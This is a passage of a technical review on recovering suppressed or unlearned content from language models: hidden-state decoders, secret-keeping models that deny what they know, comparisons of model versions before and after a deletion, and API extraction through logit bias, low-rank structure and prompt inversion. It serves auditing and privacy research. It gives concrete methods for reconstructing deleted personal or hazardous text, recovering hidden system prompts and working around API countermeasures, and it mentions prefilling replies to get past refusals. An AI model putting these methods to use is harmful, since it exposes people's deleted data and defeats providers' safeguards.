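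Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for hidden content by training a separate decoder for each layer of each unlearned model. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's output layer. They trained it on 80% of the forget-set questions and answers, keeping the rest of the model fixed, and then had it generate answers to the other 20% of the questions. They used the same benchmarks and models as in their leak@k study.

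On TOFU, models unlearned with almost every method leaked more from their hidden states than from their output. On MUSE, the models almost never continued the forgotten articles word for word, but the decoders recovered a significant amount of that text at several layers. On WMDP, a judge model scored the ordinary replies of the models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO close to zero, but the decoders' replies revealed substantially more.

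One MUSE question asks in what year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish. The answer is 2005. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders at layer 28, three layers before the last, gave 2005 for all three.

RMU's results depended most on the type of test. It had the lowest accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions (31.2%, versus 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO), and linear probes in the original WMDP study also found little. Yet the free-form decoders extracted more from RMU than from SimNPO or NPO. A multiple-choice test depends on how the model ranks four letters at one position. A method can scramble that ranking without removing the information the model needs to write out the answer.

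### Could the decoder have learned the answer itself?

Reisizadeh and colleagues used Llama 2 7B for MUSE. The model's output matrix has about 131 million entries, while MUSE supplies only 100 question-and-answer pairs for the forgotten news. A decoder of that size could memorise its training answers without using any information from the hidden states. As a control, they tested the decoder on questions outside its training set, which rules out plain memorisation.

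Even on held-out questions, a decoder's score may partly reflect what it learned in training. On TOFU, unless the split keeps each author's 20 questions together, a decoder can learn about an author from 16 of them and use that to answer the other four. It also learns what answers in the set typically look like, which helps it with guessable questions. On WMDP, the judge scores answers from 1 to 4, so a decoder trained on hazardous biology might earn partial credit just by writing fluently about the subject.

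Two further controls would address this. Researchers could train the same decoder on the hidden states of a retrained reference, where any success must come from guessing or from the decoder's own training. They could also shuffle the training answers among the questions to see how well a decoder does when it can learn only what answers are typical. The study used neither control, so its scores combine what the unlearned model retained with what the decoder learned. A decoder that had learned only to answer with a year would be unlikely to pick the right one three times, as happened in the O'Grady example, but that is a single example selected for illustration.

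The paper's own unlearning method, PARS, trains the model against such decoders so that even a well-trained decoder predicts the forget set badly. On MUSE, the score for reproducing articles word for word rose to 26.8 with PARS after 75 steps of relearning, compared with 41.5 with NPO. On TOFU, both methods scored 20.4 after relearning.

PARS also had a large effect on the output probabilities. A membership test called Min-K%++ expresses each token's log-probability as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for the whole vocabulary, then averages the lowest-scoring 40% of the tokens in a text. The original model scored −1.8 on TOFU's forget set, NPO −3.6 and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better unlearning. They give no score for a retrained reference, but one would be very unlikely to score near −104.6, so PARS has probably replaced a leak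 in the hidden states with severe over-suppression at the output.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Some researchers give a model a secret of their choosing, so they already know what information it contains. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version learned to give hints about one secret word without ever saying it, and the word never appeared in its training data or prompt. While one version hinted at "smile", the lens gave that word a high probability around layers 30 to 37.

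The researchers averaged the lens probabilities at layer 32 over the whole reply, leaving out the words the model had written. Over ten prompts, the secret word was the top token at least once for 35% of the models and among the top five at least once for 75%. Asking for the word directly never worked, but another language model guessed it from the hints alone for 95% of the models.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, followed in October and used three kinds of secret. The first was again a word. The second was an instruction in the prompt, encoded in Base64, which the model followed but would not decode for the user. The third was the user's gender, which the model used in its advice while denying that it knew. A smaller language model acted as auditor and guessed the secret from one exchange, with or without extra information.

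The table gives the auditor's accuracy for the word and the gender. Random guessing would get the gender right 50% of the time. For the instruction, the table gives a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

| Prompts | Information for the auditor | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The exchange only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary | Plus top lens tokens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
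| Direct questions | The exchange only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Direct questions | Plus top lens tokens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Direct questions | Plus tokens most similar to the hidden state | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Direct questions | Plus descriptions of active features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Direct questions | Plus a reply that begins "My secret is:" | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Direct questions | Plus a user's turn written by the model | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

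The feature descriptions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into parts people can often interpret. In the last two methods, the researchers write the beginning of a turn and the model continues it.

The lens helped the auditor in five of the six comparisons, and a control suggests that it helped because its tokens carried information about the secret, not just because they listed plausible words. When the tokens came from the original Gemma model, the auditor's accuracy on the secret word fell to 19.4%, lower than with no tokens.

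The lens still did worse than the two continuation methods on direct questions, because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and its hidden states may then contain no trace of it. The lens also reads only single next tokens, which suits a secret word much better than an instruction of several words. The continuation methods start the model past the point where it would refuse, much as Qi and colleagues did by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer. The continuation methods did poorly on the secret word, where training had strongly suppressed that one English token, and asking for the word in another language worked better.

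How the researchers build such models also affects how well the lens works. In an earlier draft of the October study, the word and gender models were trained only on data related to their secrets. This left such a strong trace in their hidden states that techniques for reading those states worked unrealistically well on the word models. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat data. The May paper does not mention adding such data, so its lens results may be inflated too.

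It is also easier to recover a secret from a secret-keeping model than a forgotten answer from an unlearned one. Giving hints or following the instruction depends on the secret, so the secret-keeping model must represent it somewhere while generating text. The unlearned model's output no longer depends on the forgotten answer.

For an outside auditor, access may matter more than the strength of the technique. Cywiński and colleagues note that external auditors of unreleased models generally see only inputs and outputs. They therefore can't use the lens or any trained decoder, but they can still use the two continuation methods if the developer lets them write the beginning of a turn.

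## Comparing log-probabilities from before and after an update

A provider that deletes a fact by retraining without it deploys the retrained reference itself. In the Voss example, Cairo ranks fourth in that model, at 7.6%, which doesn't reveal that it was the deleted answer. But someone who kept the old model's probabilities can identify the answer by comparing the two models. From the old model to the retrained one, Cairo's log-probability falls by 2.55 nats, while every other token's rises by 3.45 nats.

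### Phrases that an update exposes

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, studied this comparison on small language models. Their observer can send any text to both versions and see the full distribution from each. Most of their experiments added private text to the training data, but they point out that deleting text is the same change in reverse. Honouring a deletion request can therefore expose the data the user wanted removed.

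They give each phrase *t*₁ … *t*ₙ a differential score:

DS = Σᵢ [*p*with(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁) − *p*without(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)]

*p*with comes from the model whose training data included the private text, and *p*without comes from the model trained without it. Each token adds at most 1, so a five-token phrase scores at most 5. A variant divides each difference by *p*without, which gives more weight to tokens that are unlikely without the private text. There are too many possible phrases to score them all, so the researchers used a beam search, which extends a set of phrases one token at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring ones.

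One experiment compared a model trained on Reddit comments with a model trained on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. Starting from the word "Turkey", a search that used both models ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. The phrase occurs six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search that used only the updated model did not rank it in the top 10,000.

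Other phrases were harder to recover. "Israel sealed off the occupied lands", which occurred twice, reached the top few results only when the search started from its first five words. Some high-scoring phrases, such as "Saudi troops surrounded village", never occurred in the messages, although "our troops surrounded village" did. An observer could learn the subject of the private text this way but could not assume that every result was a direct quotation.

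### Extrapolating through the old model

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, applied the idea to larger models and to exact unlearning, which means retraining without the forget set. They assumed the observer had kept the old model or its saved logits and knew how each deleted passage began. For a medical record, the observer might know the patient's name and date of birth.

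Their method treats the old model as a blend of the new model and *q*, the distribution of the deleted text:

*p*old ∝ *p*new^(1−λ) · *q*^λ

The value of λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of training on the deleted text. Taking logarithms, solving for *q* and writing *w* for 1/λ gives, up to a constant,

log *q* = log *p*new + *w* (log *p*old − log *p*new)

Setting *w* to 0 gives the new model and setting it to 1 gives the old one. A value above 1 extrapolates beyond the old model.

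Suppose that the old model had learned Voss's birthplace only weakly, with a logit of 2.6 for Cairo instead of 7.

| | New model | Old model | Old minus new (nats) | Combination, *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 56.1% | 43.1% | −0.26 | 20.1% |
| Rome | 20.6% | 15.9% | −0.26 | 7.4% |
| Oslo | 12.5% | 9.6% | −0.26 | 4.5% |
| Cairo | 7.6% | 28.9% | +1.34 | 66.8% |
| "the" | 2.8% | 2.1% | −0.26 | 1.0% |
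| "seven" | 0.4% | 0.3% | −0.26 | 0.1% |

Both models answer Paris under greedy decoding. In the combination, Cairo scores −2.58 + 2 × 1.34 = 0.10 and Paris scores −0.58 − 2 × 0.26 = −1.10, so the answer is Cairo, and the observer doesn't need a list of possible cities to find it.

Extrapolation also magnifies accidental differences between very unlikely tokens. A senseless token with a log-probability of −14 nats in the old model and −30 in the new one would score 2, higher than Cairo. Wu and colleagues therefore consider only tokens at least 0.00001 times as probable as the old model's top token, or within 11.5 nats of it, which excludes the senseless token.

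### How much text the combination recovered

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and Llama 2 7B on each dataset to produce the old models. To produce the new models, they fine-tuned the original pretrained weights on the same data minus a randomly chosen 10%. They then gave the old model, the new model or the combination the start of each deleted passage and had it continue greedily. The start was the question for TOFU and the first half of the text for MUSE and WMDP. The WMDP text came from ordinary biology papers, not the hazardous multiple-choice questions. The researchers also generated 1,000 synthetic patient records and deleted 100 of them.

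The table shows how often each method recovered the rest of a passage exactly, meaning the output contained every remaining word in the right order.

| Dataset | Model | New model | Old model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE news | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
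| TOFU | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.3% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| WMDP biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Patient records | Phi-1.5 | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The new models alone recovered almost nothing, as expected after retraining. The combination recovered more than the old model every time, but the gain varied widely. On MUSE, recovery more than doubled for Phi-1.5 but rose by only a seventh for Llama 2.

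Wu and colleagues attribute small gains to strong memorisation. When they trained Phi-1.5 for more epochs (passes through the data), the combination's advantage gradually shrank. If the old model already ranks the right token first, there is nothing to correct. The equation is consistent with this, because more training on the text means a larger λ and a *w* closer to 1, and at *w* = 1 the combination is the old model. An observer with the original Voss model, which gave Cairo 97.1%, would not need the new model at all.

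Memorisation does not explain every row, though. On the biology papers, Llama 2 had memorised less than Phi-1.5 and still gained less. One possible reason is *w*, which was set to 1.4 for Llama 2 and 2.0 for Phi-1.5 on all three benchmarks. Those values worked best on MUSE, where Llama 2 had memorised far more, and by the paper's reasoning weaker memorisation needs a larger *w*. A real observer would have a similar problem choosing *w*, since measuring how much text each value recovers requires knowing the text.

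### Why perfect retraining does not prevent this

All the leaked information about the deleted passages comes from the old model, since the retrained model contains none. In the old model's log-probabilities, that information is mixed with predictions from general knowledge of language. The retrained model's log-probabilities measure this general knowledge, so subtracting them leaves the part that came from the deleted text. Auditors want a retrained reference for the same reason and usually cannot afford one, but here the provider releases it.

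This also limits how much of the leak can be blamed on the deletion. In five of the eight rows, the old model alone recovered more than half as much as the combination did, and anyone who had that model could have extracted this much before the deletion. An observer might also be able to do without the retrained model. If the old model was fine-tuned from a public one, the public model could serve as the baseline instead, a case that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues raise. Wu and colleagues don't report results with a public baseline, so it is unclear how much of their gain requires the retrained model. However, a public baseline would bring out all of the fine-tuning data, while the retrained model singles out the data that somebody asked to have removed.

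### Who could make the comparison

The observer must have saved the old model or its log-probabilities before the deletion. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that compliance normally requires a provider to take the old model offline as soon as the new one is ready, so no one can compare the two. This objection is reasonable for hosted models but fails for open-weight releases, because a provider cannot recall downloaded copies. Models on phones are an intermediate case, since some users install updates late.

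Insiders may also have both versions. *TRACE* (2026), a study of reconstruction from two model versions, notes that companies keep old versions for audits and for undoing faulty updates, so engineers and auditors may have access to both. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model, each participant may routinely receive successive versions.

Wu and colleagues also consider a user of a hosted model who saved the logits from an earlier attempt to extract data. The user would have to notice the update, and the saved logits would be much less useful than a saved model. Suppose the old model continued a passage with "Paris" and the user recorded the distributions along that continuation. If the combination of old and new distributions now picks "Cairo", the user can't continue without the old model's distribution after "Cairo", which they never requested. Saved logits can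 therefore reveal a one-token answer, but recovering a long passage would require luck or a very large archive. With open-weight models, the observer can compute any missing distributions.

Access to both versions can also reveal information about other people's data. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that comparing the two versions made it easier to tell whether an example was in the retained training data, although the experiments covered only image classifiers.

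### Approximate unlearning

Methods such as gradient ascent and NPO change the old model without retraining it. Wu and colleagues tested several of these on TOFU with Phi-1.5. The old model alone recovered 7.0% of the answers. Combining it with the updated model recovered 12.0% with exact unlearning, 9.0% with gradient difference, 8.0% with NPO and 7.3% with gradient ascent.

The gains were smallest for the models that unlearning had damaged most. Scores on the retain set were 0.57 after retraining, 0.52 after gradient difference, 0.28 after NPO and 0.24 after gradient ascent. A damaged model is a poor baseline because the difference between the versions reflects the damage as well as the deleted text. Part of the difference in gains may instead come from the *w* of only 1.2 that Wu and colleagues used for the approximate methods.

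*TRACE* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in a different setting. Its observer has both sets of weights but knows nothing about the deleted text. The observer first compares the two models' input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Unlearning mainly changes the embeddings of tokens that occur in the deleted text, so the comparison yields a short list of candidate tokens. A beam search then assembles these into sentences, preferring those that have low perplexity in the old model and much higher perplexity in the new one.

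When NPO was used to delete eight MUSE sentences at a time from Llama 2 7B, this search recovered 95% of them exactly. A search that ranked sentences only by the old model's perplexity recovered 37.5%. These rates are the share of deleted sentences that appear anywhere in the output. The search's target was about 12 sentences for every eight deleted, so some results must be wrong or duplicates.

For a smaller model, TinyLlama, *TRACE* compares levels of access and includes exact retraining.

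| Update | What the observer has | Deleted sentences recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | Both sets of weights | 51.25% |
| NPO | Token probabilities from both versions | 27.5% |
| Exact retraining | Both versions | 5% |

In this test, exact retraining leaked far less than NPO, whereas in the study by Wu and colleagues it gave the observer the largest gain. The difference is probably due to what the observer starts with. An observer who has none of the deleted text can find it only if it stands out from all other text. A targeted update such as NPO mainly changes the scores of the deleted sentences, while retraining also shifts the scores of many unrelated sentences by chance. An observer who already has half of a passage doesn't have to find it, and benefits more from comparison with a model that never trained on it.

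### Defences

Wu and colleagues tried to hide a deletion by adding unrelated text during retraining, but recovery of the deleted text fell only slightly, even when they added ten times as much text as they had deleted. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had found the same with an invented phrase planted in the data. Its differential score stayed at about 3.0 out of 5 even when the update also added as much public text as the original dataset contained.

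Adding noise to the training updates reduces recovery more but also does more harm to the new model's performance. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, enough noise lowered the recovery rate from combining the two models to roughly that of the old model alone, but the new model then performed barely better on the retain set than one with no fine-tuning. No change to the new model can push recovery below the old model's rate, because the observer can always ignore the new model and use the old one.

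Differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence a model, can also protect the old model if the provider uses it from the start. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained both the old and updated models this way, and a planted phrase's score fell from 3.94 to at most 0.002. Next-word accuracy also fell, from about 23% to between 12% and 13%, and the models mostly predicted very common words.

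Later proposals have not solved the problem. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing defences, including one against comparisons of the two versions, had limited effect. *UnlearnShield* (2026) perturbs the new model's weights before release, but it was demonstrated on an image classifier. In *TRACE*, fine-tuning the new model on retained text only partly reduced recovery, and compressing its weights to 4 bits left the 95% rate unchanged.

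A provider may even want a large difference between the versions. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) uses the average fall in log-probability on a user's data as evidence that the provider deleted it. If the fall is too small to distinguish deleted from retained data, further training aims for a fall of at least 6 nats per token (a 6-nat fall makes a token about 400 times less likely). An observer with both versions would then have a stronger signal to search for.

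To keep outsiders from seeing this gap, Tiwary and colleagues generate replies with the old model and show users only those whose log-probability has not fallen too far in the new one. But this keeps the old model in use with the deleted data still in its weights, which is hard to reconcile with a request to delete that data.

Limiting what the updated model returns can reduce leakage without making the model less accurate. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues gave their observer the complete old model but only the top *k* tokens from the updated one. As *k* fell, the observer's search found fewer phrases typical of the private text.

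## How much of the distribution an API reveals

Until March 2024, users of OpenAI's API could work out the full next-token distribution from lists of only the most likely tokens. A slower form of the technique still worked after OpenAI introduced countermeasures.

### What a single list leaves open

Suppose an API returns the three most likely tokens for the Voss prompt in model B: Paris at −0.50, Rome at −1.50 and Oslo at −2.00. These log-probabilities correspond to 60.7%, 22.3% and 13.5%, or 96.5% in total. All other tokens share the remaining 3.5%, so the user can infer only that Cairo's probability is between almost zero and nearly 3.5%.

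*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works out this ambiguity in general. A hidden token can't be more likely than the least likely token the API returns, and nothing else in a single response limits how the hidden tokens share the remaining probability. In a small Qwen3 model trained on mathematics, the top 20 tokens left an average of 17.6% of the probability hidden, spread over the rest of a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. The ambiguity is much greater if an API returns raw scores instead of probabilities for the top tokens, because the user then doesn't know how much probability is hidden.

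These limits apply to one unmodified response. A user who can change the logits and ask again can learn more.

### Reading a hidden score through a known bias

Adding a bias *b* to a token's logit multiplies its exponential by e^*b* and leaves the other exponentials unchanged. The token's odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), therefore also grow by a factor of e^*b*. If the API returns the biased probability *p*′, the user can reverse the change:

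*p* / (1 − *p*) = e^−*b* × *p*′ / (1 − *p*′)

With a bias of 10, Cairo's probability in model B becomes 62.3%, or odds of 1.65. Dividing these odds by e^10, about 22,000, gives the original odds of 0.000075. Cairo's original probability is therefore about 0.0075%, a log probability of −9.50 nats. Finlayson derives this formula in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*. It needs only one request because it doesn't involve the other tokens' scores.

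The same idea works for *k* tokens at once. If all of them receive the bias *b* and their biased probabilities add up to *S*, then

*p*ᵢ = *p*′ᵢ / (e^*b* (1 − *S*) + *S*)

A large bias pushes *S* so close to 1 that rounding errors ruin the result. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, avoid this by leaving the top token unbiased and using it as a reference:

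log *p*ᵢ = log *p*′ᵢ − *b* − log *p*′top + log *p*top

The reference takes up one place on the list, so each request reveals the log-probabilities of *k* − 1 other tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and five log-probabilities per response, a full distribution takes 20,000 requests by the first method and 25,000 by the second. OpenAI's API also gave different answers to identical requests, as if it switched between several slightly different copies of the model. Correcting for four such copies raises the estimate to 133,000 requests.

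A user with no particular answer in mind could instead work down the ranking by giving a negative bias to every token already read, so that the next batch moves onto the list. This would find Cairo quickly in model A, but only after every other token in model B, where Cairo ranks last.

Carlini and colleagues showed how to recover a hidden token's probability even from a much more restricted API, such as one that returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of 0 or −1. Lowering that token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the increase reveals the hidden token's probability. This works poorly for strongly suppressed answers. Lowering Cairo in model B would raise Paris's log-probability by about 0.00005 nats, which is measurable. For a token at −28 nats, the increase would be less than a trillionth of a nat, far too small to show up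 in an ordinary 32-bit number.

### Why a few thousand scores determine the rest

A model computes its *v* logits, one per token in its vocabulary, by multiplying an output matrix by a hidden state of *d* numbers, where *d* is much smaller than *v*. Only the hidden state changes between prompts, so the possible logit vectors lie in a *d*-dimensional subspace. A user who knows that subspace can calculate all the logits for a new prompt from about *d* of them.

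Suppose model B's hidden state had only two numbers, and a user had already recovered the complete distributions for two unrelated prompts. The table gives each token's logit minus the logit for "Paris".

| | Earlier prompt 1 | Earlier prompt 2 | Voss prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Oslo | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Cairo | −6 | −6 | hidden |
| "the" | −2 | −2 | hidden |
| "seven" | −4 | −3 | hidden |

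The Voss column must be a combination of the first two. Matching Rome's −1 requires half of the first column, and matching Oslo's −1.5 then requires all of the second. Cairo's entry is therefore ½ × (−6) + (−6) = −9. Paris is at −0.50 nats, so Cairo is at −9.50. The user has found Cairo's score from the top three tokens alone, without applying any bias to this prompt.

With real models, this calculation needs far more than a list of 20 tokens. If a model has *v* = 100,000 and *d* = 4,096, and the API returns five log-probabilities per response, the user first needs complete distributions for 4,096 different prompts, which takes about 82 million requests. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would cost $410 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, or $512 with the numerically stable method. Each new prompt then takes about 820 requests instead of 20,000, or 1,024 instead of 25,000 with the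 stable method. The preparation is only needed once, and the user can publish the result for others.

### What researchers recovered in 2024

The subspace also reveals *d*, which providers often keep secret. The first *d* distributions a user collects are independent of one another, and every later one is a combination of them. Numerical errors make this cutoff slightly inexact, so researchers look for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much the collected outputs vary in each direction.

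Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. For two of them, they also recovered the output matrix.

| Model | *d* | Cost of finding *d* | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

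OpenAI confirmed that all five values of *d* were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5. Finlayson and colleagues independently collected nearly 6,000 distributions from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson's team guessed that the true *d* was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the measurement. The guess is reasonable but uncertain, since babbage-002's *d* of 1,536 is not a power of two.

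The recovered matrix matches the real one only up to an unknown linear transformation. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract any earlier layer, so the attack doesn't extract the facts stored there. It matters for suppressed content because it makes it possible to read complete distributions with far fewer queries.

After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. Users on OpenAI's developer forum noticed the change in early March 2024. According to a post in *Logit_bias does not work now*, the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user reported that the list of top tokens had grown from 5 to 20 and that a bias could no longer remove a token from it.

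### What still works when the returned numbers ignore the bias

After this change, the formulas above no longer work, because *p*′ always equals *p*. If "Cairo" is outside the top 20 tokens, a user also can't find its log-probability by using a large bias to force the model to write it. According to *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob*, a page in OpenAI's documentation for its Java library, the API returns −9999.0 for any token outside the top 20.

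However, the choice of token still depends on the bias. In an algorithm that Morris and colleagues published in 2023, the user sets the temperature to 0 and searches for the smallest bias that puts a token first. In model B, adding a bias of 50, 25 or 12.5 to Cairo produces Cairo, while a bias of 6.25 produces Paris. Each further request halves the remaining range, and after ten requests in total the user knows that the threshold lies between 8.98 and 9.08. The ordinary list gives Paris's log-probability as −0.50, and subtracting the threshold from it puts Cairo's at about −9.5 nats.

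Without log-probabilities, the most efficient method that Carlini and colleagues found for recovering a full distribution adjusts many tokens at once and needs 3.7 requests per token, compared with 0.25 for their best method with log-probabilities. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 370,000 requests instead of 25,000. But checking one suspected answer still takes only about ten requests, so withholding log-probabilities protects the output matrix much better than it protects a single suppressed token.

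This method requires a model that accepts logit bias. OpenAI's help page still describes bias values from −100 to 100 on "supported Chat Completions models". Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a full distribution without logit bias. Carlini and colleagues suggested that other settings, such as temperature, might also leak scores, but did not test this.

Chen and Gong (2026) show in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that the chosen tokens can reveal even the raw logits. Probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so in exact arithmetic nobody could tell whether a model's logits were 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875. Their method relies on rounding. The spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers is coarser above 32 than below it, so a carefully chosen pair of biases added to the logits makes the two tokens tie in the first case and the second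 token win in the other. Under their assumptions, at most 52 requests recover the exact logits of two tokens. The method worked on all 128 test inputs for a small Qwen3 model in each of three widely used serving programs.

Chen and Gong's attack works only if the logits stay the same from one request to the next, and an API can prevent it by subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias. The attack adds little to the search for a suppressed answer such as "Cairo", because the probability of "Cairo" depends on the differences between its logit and those of the other tokens, which the simpler search already measures.

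### Recovering hidden prompts

The distribution also carries information about text the user can't see. Many services put hidden instructions before the user's message, and these influence every later prediction. Morris and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct a prompt from the next-token distribution that followed it. They used a collection of 2.33 million instructions and took the distributions from Llama 2 7B and its chat version.

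Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) improved on this in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* by using the low-rank structure. About *d* log-probabilities are enough to recover a full distribution, so their inverter can read compressed distributions from many steps instead of one full distribution from a single step. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that each step would take about 4,600 log-probabilities instead of 100,277.

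The table shows how often each method recovered a prompt to Llama 2 Chat word for word. O2P, a later method, uses only the model's text output. All the inverters were trained on general instructions, so the code prompts and the chat prompts (from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness) test how well they generalise.

| What the inverter reads | General instructions | Code prompts | Chat prompts |
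|---|---|---|---|
| Text (Morris and colleagues) | 0% | not reported | not reported |
| Text (O2P) | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| One full distribution (Morris and colleagues) | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Distributions from 64 steps (Nazir and colleagues) | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

Morris and colleagues concluded from their comparison that the distribution carries far more usable information than text. O2P, a better text-based method, weakens that conclusion for a single distribution, since it nearly matched the single-distribution results on general instructions and beat them on code. Reading many steps helps partly because models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompt as they write. Some of the gain in the last row may therefore come from the generated text, though O2P's lower rates suggest that the probabilities contribute too.

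The inverter that Morris and colleagues built produced poor reconstructions until it had almost the entire distribution, and a short list of top tokens was of little use. They tested this by overwriting parts of its input, so an inverter trained specifically on short lists might do better.

Prompts were also harder to recover when the model was newer or the prompt was a real system prompt. On Llama 3 Instruct, Nazir and colleagues recovered 32.6% of general instructions and 5.1% of chat prompts. For system prompts to Llama 2 Chat, the word-overlap score was 34 to 38 out of 100, compared with 89 for general instructions. After they adapted the inverter with 50 examples from each collection of system prompts, the scores rose to between 44 and 51.

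These recovery rates are for text in the model's context, which directly influences the next token. A fact the model has unlearned may have no such influence. When Zhou and colleagues searched lower-ranked tokens, they recovered private data from the prompt far more often than from training data.

### Numerical precision and silent updates

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 log-probabilities are also enough to reveal how precisely a model stores its logits. Computers store numbers in formats of different precision, and a less precise format can represent fewer values. Each log-probability equals its token's logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. The researchers test a format by looking for a constant that, when added to all 20 log-probabilities, gives only values the format can represent.

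Suppose a format allowed only multiples of 0.5. Model B's top three log-probabilities are −0.4994, −1.4994 and −1.9994 to four decimals, and adding 3.4994 gives 3, 2 and 1.5, which are all multiples of 0.5. Adding 3.9994 would also work, so the constant is not unique in this example. Real formats have uneven spacing, and a list of 20 numbers rules out most false matches.

*Precision extraction*, a longer account of the work, reports tests with 100 prompts per model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appeared to use 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appeared to use a 16-bit format called BF16. For each model, 97 to 100 of the prompts gave the same result, but the researchers could not check the results against OpenAI's own information. Random noise in the returned numbers would defeat the method.

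BF16 also limits how precisely anyone can measure a suppressed answer. Between 16 and 32, for example, its values are 0.125 apart. This spacing is too small to hide the suppression Kaleem measured, which lowered answers by several nats or more.

Users can also use log-probabilities to detect when a provider has changed a model without announcing it. Someone who saved log-probabilities to compare a model across updates needs to know when to request new ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the letter "x" and record the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process each request together with others. The researchers therefore average each token's log-probability over many requests and test whether the averages from two periods differ by more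 than chance.

In tests on 290 altered versions of five open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It separated altered from original models with an average AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on multiple-choice questions and 0.670 for one that compares written replies. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two.

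Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, but no provider confirmed any of them. The method can't distinguish a retrained model from new hardware or software, so a detected change is weak evidence that a provider has removed or suppressed anything.

Complete distributions would help show what a provider has changed in a model. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the subspace containing a model's logits depends only on the output matrix. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only earlier layers. If the subspace changes too, the provider has probably fine-tuned the whole model. A user who sees only the top 20 tokens can't readily tell these cases apart.

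### Which suppressed answers each kind of access reaches

None of these studies measured how many suppressed answers each kind of access exposes. The table is an inference from their results and from the arithmetic of sampling.

A scoring endpoint returns the log-probability of text the user supplies. OpenAI's API offered this until 2023, when the company stopped returning log-probabilities for the user's prompt.

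| Access | Answers within reach | Requests | Must the user already suspect the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Down to about −7 nats | 1,000 | No |
| Text only | Down to about −14 nats | 1 million | No |
| Top-20 log-probabilities | All tokens above −3 nats, and less likely ones that rank in the top 20 | 1 | No |
| Text with logit bias | Any token within 100 nats of the top one | About 10 per token | Yes |
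| Scoring endpoint | Any text, however unlikely | 1 per text | Yes |
| Full logits | Every token at that position | 1 | No |

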